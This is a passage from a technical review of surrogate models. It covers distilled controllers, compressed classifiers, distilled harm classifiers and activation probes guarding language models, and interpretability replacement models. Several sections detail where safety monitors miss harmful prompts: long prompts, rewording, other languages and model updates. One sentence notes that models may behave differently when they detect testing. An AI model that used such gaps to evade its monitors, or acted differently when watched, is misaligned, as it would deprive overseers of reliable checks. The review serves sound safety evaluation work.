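None of the 21 trees passed. To find out whether the failures were real, König and colleagues also simulated episodes from 100 million random starts. Twenty of the trees broke a safety limit within 200 steps in at least one episode. One tree with a nearly perfect average score failed from only 12 of these starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of revealing that tree's problem, and a 95% chance would require about 25 million episodes. The highest-scoring trees all passed a ten-step check.

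These results show that a high average reward is weak evidence of safety, even when the reward directly measures safety. In this task, a controller earns points only until it breaks a safety limit. The results don't show whether distillation caused the failures, since the teacher might fail from the same starting states. They also don't contradict the 2018 proof, which concerned a different tree and only ten steps.

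### Three distillation studies from 2026

Newer studies still report mostly average rewards. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distils a controller for a simulated power grid. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) studies a version of cart-pole in which the controller can apply any force within a range. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) distils ten policies and then shrinks some of the trees.

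| Study | States used to measure fidelity | What the closed-loop tests measured | Evidence about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | Stressed states that the teacher reached | Reward and survival in 100 episodes | Survival, and line loads in three plotted episodes |
| Al-Tamari and Kadour | States recorded in advance | Success in 50 episodes | The pole's angle in simulation |
| Ringer and Tokic | None | Average reward | None |

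None of the three measured fidelity on the states the surrogate itself reaches, and none verified a tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, which verified a model of its drone teams, also measured fidelity on held-out recorded data.

Dmitruka and Freivalds studied a power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, whose controller chooses among 219 ways of switching connections. They trained a 199-node tree only on states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. This resembles VIPER's weighting, but it uses a physical measure of danger instead of Q to identify critical states. The tree chose the teacher's top action in 78.3% of test states and one of the teacher's top three in 99.9%.

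The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the teacher relied heavily on two of its actions. One leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and gives a single action, so a rule that always chose that action would match the tree on about 90% of them.

In closed loop, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for its teacher and 3 for a controller that did nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree did better because the teacher was only partly trained and sometimes chose poor actions at random, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. If so, a teacher that always took its top action might close part of the gap. They also distilled a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees. The forest matched the teacher's top action in only 63.3% of test states, 15 percentage points less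 than the tree, yet it also kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes.

In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The episode still counted as a success because the simulator permits short overloads. The tree also relied mainly on which elements were connected to which part of a substation, while the teacher relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. This illustrates Rudin's objection that two models can choose similar actions for different reasons. An operator who read the tree to understand the teacher would misunderstand what the teacher responds to.

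In the cart-pole study, Al-Tamari and Kadour added random noise to the teacher's actions while recording data, so that the data would include near-failures and the teacher's recoveries from them. This is simpler than DAgger, but random disturbances may not lead to the same states as the surrogate tree's own mistakes. They also gave the tree an extra input that combines the pole's angle with its turning speed. An ordinary tree tests one quantity at a time and would need many splits to approximate that combination.

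The resulting tree tests at most seven conditions per decision, and it balanced the pole for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. But it can output only as many different forces as it has leaves, so it switched rapidly between pushing left and right where the teacher made small, smooth corrections. The reward doesn't penalise this switching, which could wear out a real motor. Al-Tamari and Kadour describe the pole's swing as mathematical proof of stability, but 50 successful episodes are not a proof. They also report that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians and that it stays within the failure limit of 0.209 radians, which can't both be true.

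Ringer and Tokic allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves. In most of their ten tasks, the tree scored about as well as its teacher, and in one version of a lunar landing game it scored 233 to the teacher's 149. The tree did much worse than its teacher on the two hardest tasks, scoring 5,023 to 8,898 in half-cheetah and 1,815 to 3,917 in a walking task.

Ringer and Tokic's pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and measures the average reward again. If the reward has fallen too far, it restores the nodes and tries smaller groups. They include this check because some rarely visited nodes are crucial for a high reward. But the check could miss a node that prevents a crash in one episode out of 1,000. If a crash forfeits the whole reward, removing that node lowers the average by at most about 0.1%, which normal variation between episodes would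 hide. For a safety mechanism, rarely used branches may be the most important ones, so pruning by visits needs a separate test for the dangers those branches handle.

### Training small trees directly

Engineers who only want a small controller don't need to imitate a network. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) search for the tree that earns the most reward among all trees of a given size. They express the task and the tree as one optimisation problem, then use a solver to look for the best tree and try to prove that no better one exists. They compare this method with VIPER on 13 small tasks, using trees with at most seven tests and eight leaves. They score each tree on a scale where 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the best policy of any size.

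After two hours, the direct method had matched or beaten VIPER on 11 of the 13 tasks. In a task where an agent crosses a slippery 12-by-12 grid with holes in the ice, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree 0.68. The teacher often took a route through the right side of the grid, and VIPER used some of its tree's few leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. But the tree was too small to represent the teacher's complicated route, so its agent never reached that area and walked into holes on the left side.

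Imitation can teach a surrogate actions that suit only the teacher, even when the surrogate chooses the actions during training. Q(s,a) measures an action's value if the teacher takes over afterwards, so an action can score highly because the teacher would handle the difficult steps that follow. If the surrogate is too simple to handle those steps, a different action would be better for it. VIPER also keeps the teacher's first runs in its dataset, including states that the tree may never reach.

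The direct method needs a complete model of the task, including the probability of every transition, and its running time can grow exponentially. The method proved its tree optimal on seven tasks and ran out of time on the other six. In tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, VIPER scored 0.80 and the direct method scored 0.43.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that does not need a complete model. It trains a tree by trial and error with the same kind of algorithm that trains neural networks. Small adjustments to a tree usually have no effect until a decision suddenly flips, so the algorithm gets no signal about how to improve the tree. SYMPOL therefore uses the real tree to choose actions but treats the tree's hard decisions as smooth when it calculates how to improve them.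 The table compares average rewards over 25 test episodes, where higher is better.

| Task | Neural network | Directly trained tree | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |

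Across the study's environments, the directly trained trees had about 50 nodes on average after pruning, compared with 60 and 292 for the distilled trees. Marton and colleagues used a simpler distillation method than VIPER, but in a separate comparison they found that the two methods did about equally well when the trees had to be small. Direct training helped most on the pendulum and the lunar lander. On the lander, however, every tree did far worse than the network, so a small tree can perform poorly even when it is trained directly.

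Because the tree is the policy, reading it can reveal what the policy has learned. In one of Marton and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and neither changed position during training. The agent succeeded every time. Its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, and the tree had no rule for finding the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had predicted from the tree. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree solved the modified task. With a distilled tree, they would first have had to find out whether the network also lacked the missing rule. However, a directly trained tree can't explain a network already in use, because it didn't learn from that network.

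Training a tree directly doesn't make it safe either. König and colleagues checked three of SYMPOL's high-scoring cart-pole trees, and none was proved safe for 200 steps. To improve such trees, their method takes regions where the verifier finds that the tree may break a safety limit, traces them back ten steps to states where a better action could still help, and starts half of the new training episodes there. This raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same procedure without these starting states reached at least 85.2, so much of the gain came from more training and from keeping only trees that did at least as well in verification.

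In a second task, a car has to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. The method produced a tree with a complete proof in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 without the special starts. The verifier couldn't complete a proof covering all 200 steps for any cart-pole tree, mostly because it ran out of memory. The improved cart-pole trees also scored lower in ordinary tests, averaging 423 out of 500 instead of 496. König and colleagues think this is probably because the extra training episodes ended at step 200, while the tests continued to step 500.

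## Experiments that compress classifiers and language-model safeguards

A controller's mistakes usually lower its reward, so testing may expose them. A classifier judges each input separately. If a compressed version fails on one rare kind of input, its overall accuracy barely changes, even if the classifier was built specifically to detect that kind of input.

### What pruned image classifiers lost

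Engineers can compress a network by pruning it, which sets many of its weights to zero, or by quantizing it, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied which classes and images compression affects most. For each compression setting, they trained 30 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then tested whether accuracy on each class had changed by a different amount from overall accuracy. They also looked for images on which the most common answer of the 30 compressed networks differed from that of the 30 uncompressed networks.

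| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes with an unusual change | Images with a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | | |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Some classes did better than average and others worse, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. The images whose answers changed were already harder for the original networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 81% of the other images.

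The smaller numbers in the table are weak evidence. Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance level, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would show an unusual change by chance, and 16-bit weights produced only 58. Those weights lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points but changed the answer for 2,019 images. Many of these images may be near-ties whose answers would change between any two sets of 30 networks. The results for heavy pruning are much stronger evidence.

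A new answer is also not always worse. In one study, 85 participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images with new answers and 9% of the others. They also found that 44% of the images with new answers required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others.

The effect depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the weights significantly affected only two of the ten classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the network had enough spare capacity for this easier task. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) studied pruning on medical images, where some important conditions are rare. They tested four pruning methods on two datasets, removing up to 95% of the weights, and also concluded that overall performance is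 not enough to judge a compressed model. How well pruning preserved the explanations of the model's predictions depended mainly on the method used.

### Large harm classifiers distilled into small ones

The rare inputs for a safeguard are the harmful ones. Most studies of language-model safeguards count errors by comparing a classifier's decisions with harmfulness labels, not with a teacher's decisions. In the rest of this section, the miss rate is therefore the share of harmful inputs that a classifier allows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks.

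In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) distilled Llama Guard 3, a harm classifier with 8 billion parameters, into a student with 435 million. They trained the student to match both the teacher's probabilities and the labels in an existing dataset, giving the two goals equal weight. Because the dataset's harmful prompts varied little, they added 100,000 synthetic ones and had the teacher label them. The student cost about a quarter as much to run as the teacher and needed 12% of the memory. The table compares F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful inputs that a classifier catches with the share of the inputs it flags that are harmful. A perfect score is 1.

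| Benchmark | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.724 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.628 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.736 |

The student scores higher on average but lower on two of the four benchmarks. It had an advantage on WildGuardMix because its training data included other examples from that dataset. F1 doesn't show whether the student's errors are misses or false alarms.

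da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, report the two separately. They used the same teacher to label about 97,000 prompts and trained students with between 4 million and 500 million parameters. Their test set has 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, with labels that don't come from the teacher. If the teacher had labelled the test set, the scores would have measured only agreement with it.

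| Classifier | Parameters | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 26.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 500 million | 29.2% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 22.9% | 10.3% |

The DistilBERT student takes about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary desktop processor. It misses fewer harmful prompts than its teacher but raises twice as many false alarms. All three classifiers used the same cutoff of 0.5, so part of the difference may only reflect how readily each one flags a prompt as harmful.

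Training data with few harmful examples can bias a student towards allowing everything. About two thirds of the prompts here were safe, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare categories of harm. Without this weighting, the miss rate of one of the smallest students rose from 51% to 74%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 17% to 9%. Anyone who measured only false alarms would have mistaken this for an improvement.

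These totals don't show how faithfully a student copies its teacher. The Qwen2.5 student missed 1,683 harmful prompts and the teacher missed 1,520. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the two agree on 97% of the test set, and the student allows 163 harmful prompts that the teacher blocks. If their errors don't overlap at all, they agree on 49%, and the student allows 1,683 harmful prompts that the teacher blocks. The amount of overlap matters mainly to someone who uses the student to explain the teacher.

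### Agreement and missed harm at a realistic base rate

Harmful prompts make up 91% of that test set, but they are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is harmful and the error rates stay the same. A million exchanges would then include 1,000 harmful ones.

| Classifier | Harmful exchanges allowed | Harmless exchanges blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 264 | 48,285 | 95.1% |
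| Qwen2.5 student | 292 | 38,295 | 96.1% |
| Never block | 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% |

The student is more accurate than its teacher although it allows 28 more harmful exchanges, and a policy of never blocking is more accurate than both. Only 1.8% of the prompts that the student blocked here were harmful, compared with 99.4% on the test set. The false-alarm counts are probably higher than they would be in ordinary traffic, because da Cruz Filho and colleagues deliberately included many harmless prompts that look harmful.

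The rate of agreement with the teacher also hides misses, as it did for the chemical plant monitor. Suppose two other students each agree with the teacher on all but 736 of the million exchanges, or 99.93% of the time. One allows all 736 harmful exchanges that the teacher blocks, which gives it a miss rate of 100%. The other allows 736 harmless exchanges that the teacher blocks by mistake, so it has the same miss rate as the teacher and fewer false alarms.

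A random sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain only about ten harmful ones, so testers need a separate collection of harmful inputs to measure the miss rate. The measurement is less informative if those inputs are less realistic.

### Probes on a model's activations

A language model computes many activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. It adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a simple probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

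Their probe for Claude Sonnet 4 computes a weighted sum of the activations from all layers. They trained it to reproduce the probabilities that a large harm classifier assigned to complete exchanges, so the probe is a surrogate for that classifier and doesn't describe how Claude Sonnet 4 itself works.

The probe must give a score after every token, although each training label covers a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one open with the same harmless question, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that question. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so a low score on a harmless opening carries almost no penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't trigger an alarm.

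They compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attacks, with each system set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the smaller classifier and slightly more than against the larger one. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a language model with 501 billion. The probe carries a summary of the conversation forward from token to token. To label the training data, a language-model judge divided long conversations into chunks and answered a series of policy questions about each one. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.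 The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a large general-purpose language model prompted with the same policy.

| Cutoff, set on separate harmless conversations | Misses by the probe | Misses by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at most 1% of them | 35.0% of chunks | 72.3% of chunks |
| Flags at most 5% of them | 6.9% of chunks | 27.3% of chunks |

At the looser cutoff, the probe misses 5.9% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 misses 7.4%, so the gap almost disappears for whole conversations. The probe's main advantage at this cutoff is finding where in a conversation the harm occurs.

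The same judge labelled the training and test chunks. It left chunks unlabelled when it was uncertain, and Alfano and colleagues excluded these from the test. The 6.9% therefore measures how often the probe disagrees with the judge about chunks that the judge confidently labelled harmful. The probe may be right in some disagreements. When the researchers inspected chunks that the probe had flagged and the judge had labelled harmless, many appeared to be harmful.

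An automatic judge can also overstate an increase in harm. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), native speakers read answers from models that had been trained further, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Three of the four readers confirmed that one model's answers had become more harmful, but the increase they found was only about 40% to 75% of what a harm classifier had measured.

### Long conversations, new topics and other languages

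In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes without very long prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Classifier | Misses, short prompts | Misses, several turns | Misses, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
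|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the prompt | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that uses the highest short-window average | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe that uses the highest single-token scores | 9.5% | 20.9% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

In a very long prompt, one harmful request hardly changes the average, so the first probe misses nearly all such requests. The third probe adds up the highest scores in the prompt. It catches every harmful request in long prompts but also blocks most harmless long prompts. Averaging over windows of ten tokens solves most of the problem. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much.

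A combined score can hide such failures. Kramár and colleagues rank classifiers by an average error that gives false alarms on ordinary traffic much more weight than missed attacks, because attacks are rare. One probe misses 88% of the attacks in long prompts, but its average error is only 3.5%. It therefore ranks ahead of a probe that misses none of those attacks but blocks 6.5% of ordinary long prompts, for an average error of 4.5%.

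Alfano and colleagues' results also vary with the source of the data. At the stricter cutoff, their probe misses 7.9% of harmful conversations from the synthetic data that made up part of its training set, but 27.3% of those from real deployments. It misses 32.4% of harmful isolated requests, which differ in format from the long conversations it was trained on. At the looser cutoff, it flags only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Detection gets worse as conversations get longer, although only 29 of the test conversations were longer than 128,000 tokens.

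New topics can cause much larger differences. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests safeguards against the policies of particular fields. On a test about the International Baccalaureate, a school programme, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety raised no false alarms but missed 97.5% of the violations. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail missed 39.1%, with false alarms on 4.5% of the permitted inputs. Even within general harm detection, a classifier's error rates on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its error rates on another. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a small classifier that misses 30.1% of harmful responses on one benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. On a second benchmark, it misses 7.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 27.0%.

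*SingGuard* (2026) reports that, in languages other than English, several safeguards err mostly by missing harmful prompts, which "inflates accuracy but collapses recall" (recall is the share of harmful prompts that a safeguard catches). Distillation on many languages doesn't necessarily help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training three open models to refuse harmful requests, by having them imitate OpenAI's o1-mini on about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, made them less safe.

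Another weakness of probes is that their inputs change whenever developers update the language model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test a probe only on the version they built it for. After an update, a probe may still score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, but if all the scores have shifted, the old cutoff produces a different false-alarm rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that checking whether the probe still ranks prompts correctly misses most damaging updates, but estimating the false-alarm rate at the old cutoff on a trusted set of harmless prompts detects most of them.

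Models may also behave differently in tests than in use when they detect signs of testing, so agreement measured in tests may not hold in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use that earlier tests had not captured.

### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues also built a two-stage safeguard. It allows prompts that their probe scores below a lower cutoff, blocks those that score above an upper cutoff, and sends the rest to a larger model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower average error than using either the probe or Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost. These error estimates are very uncertain.

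In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), combining a probe with a language model that performed worse than the probe still gave better results than either alone, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

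The final system therefore uses the probe in both stages. The probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final decision depends on a weighted combination of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal and used about one fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on all traffic. People hired to attack the system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier. These counts are too small to show which system is more robust.

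Because the second stage can't correct the first stage's misses, the misses of both stages add up. If the first stage escalates 97% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 90% of those, the whole safeguard misses nearly 13% of all harmful exchanges.

Extra stages help less when they all miss the same inputs. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that monitors with nearly perfect results on familiar kinds of prompts did far worse on reworded ones. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors, including text classifiers and probes, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On one set of harmful requests, the monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the language model refused as one that it answered. Misses were therefore more common on the requests that the model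 answered, where they do the most harm. At the same false-alarm rate, all seven monitors combined did worse than the best one alone.

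## Experiments with simplified models of a network's internals

Distilled trees and classifiers copy a network's outputs, so they can reach the same answers through different steps, as Rudin objected. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability build simplified models whose internal steps are also supposed to match the network's, so that people can follow how the network gets from input to output. Such a surrogate can fail by giving the wrong output or by reaching the right one through steps the network doesn't take.

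### Replacement models

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a stand-in that Anthropic built for the MLPs in two of its models. This "cross-layer transcoder" consists of units called features, which are easier to label than neurons. For example, one feature responds to the word "digital", and another makes the model more likely to name a sport.

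Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises reconstruction errors and feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

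In the replacement model, the transcoder replaces all the MLPs, and attention is unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Errors also compound across layers, because a small error at one layer gives the next layer slightly unfamiliar inputs, much as a distilled controller's mistakes lead it into unfamiliar states.

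### Error terms

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model and record what the features miss at each MLP:

MLP output = reconstruction from features + error term.

The corrected model adds the error terms back as constants and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation (a rescaling step) at their original values. It matches the original model exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because a transcoder with random features would also match after the same correction. The important measure is how much of the computation depends on the error terms.

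The researchers draw that computation as an attribution graph, which shows how the prompt's tokens and the active features influence one another and the output. Error terms appear as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs, so their origins can't be traced. A graph's completeness score is the share of the input to its important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. Its replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because losses accumulate with each step. If error terms supply 10% of the input at every step, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the influence can be traced back through five steps.

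An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers can test it by changing features inside that model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one pathway that computes the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the correct tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same logic, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

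Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. The graphs also don't explain attention. When Haiku picked 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed it copying the letter of the correct option, but not how it identified that option.

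Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, and newer projects have extended it. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on two small language models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, which raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to an image generator, replacing 32 MLPs at once.

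Without error terms, how often a replacement model matches the original varies widely. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched it on 98.7% of tokens. This result isn't comparable with that of Ameisen and colleagues, because the study used prompts from its own memory tasks, whereas they had filtered out easy tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives a figure of about 50% for cross-layer transcoders.

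### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new networks in which most weights are zero, instead of approximating a finished network. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

The networks learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze each part of the network outside the circuit at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) networks that predicted code equally well.

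The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. The other 32 aren't needed for this task but may matter on other inputs.

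Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse networks will probably never match the most capable models, and that keeping sparse networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. A sparse network is therefore an impractical replacement for a large model, though it might help to explain one.

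For that purpose, Gao and colleagues trained sparse networks together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse network and an existing dense one at every layer. Training also optimizes hybrids, which run some layers of one network and then switch to the other, to match the dense network's output. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense network. This made the dense network much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Because the researchers chose both signals by hand, these results show that some signals carry over but don't establish that the dense network uses the same circuits.

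*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses an automatic method to look for interpretable descriptions of single weights. In sparse networks, the method found descriptions for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on performance, compared with 0–3% in dense networks.

### Circuit scores depend on how researchers remove the rest

To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the result depends heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the network. Their main example is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

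The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full network prefer the correct name:

score = (circuit's preference for "Mary" over "John") / (full network's preference) × 100%.

The paper that introduced the circuit reported a score of 87%, measured by replacing the output of each component outside the circuit with an average. Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable choices, such as cutting individual connections, substituting values from a different sentence, or disabling components at every word instead of only at certain positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full network's did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

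Even the order of averaging can change the score. Suppose the full network's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences first gives a score of 2 / 2.5 = 80%, while scoring each sentence first and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%. Neither figure shows that the circuit is far from the network on both sentences. In the GPT-2 data, the middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

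Miller and colleagues also studied tiny networks compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit should be obvious. One connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same for every input of a given length. This connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers test it by setting its value to zero, which breaks the program, but not if they substitute the value from another such input, which changes nothing. Miller and colleagues conclude that to define a circuit, researchers must specify how they will remove everything else, as well as which prompts they will use.

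This is a serious problem for safety because a component may act only when a rare trigger appears. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the component has the same value throughout the test, so freezing it at that value has no effect and a circuit without it can get a perfect score.

Gao and colleagues partly address such concerns by also deleting the circuit and confirming that the network then fails at the task. They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which the network must still perform the task when a supposedly irrelevant node's value is replaced with any other value it takes on ordinary data.

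### Simplifications that fail on new data

A simplified model can also match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks handled new arrangements of brackets almost perfectly, but got about 75% right when the nesting was deeper than in training.

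Each network compares brackets using lists of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues reduced these to the four directions in which the numbers varied most, a common first step in interpreting a network. On familiar arrangements, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. The original still did well on new arrangements, but the simplified network often made different predictions. The four directions recorded whether the nesting depth was odd or even but recorded the exact depth imprecisely, so the simplified network tended to match brackets at the wrong depth.

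Another simplification, forcing the network to attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, had the opposite effect. The simplified network matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a network will do in new situations.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to predict Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted only characters the original network predicted correctly. Simplifying a head that helps copy earlier words reduced agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in programming languages that were new to the network. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because other clues in human-written code make brackets easier to predict.

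*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers a reason for such failures. In one experiment, a network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When only the two strongest directions were kept, it still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions. How strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how common the feature is and how hard it is to compute, so simplification may remove rare and complicated features first. Hooker and colleagues' pruned image classifiers also did worst on images that were already difficult.

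### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

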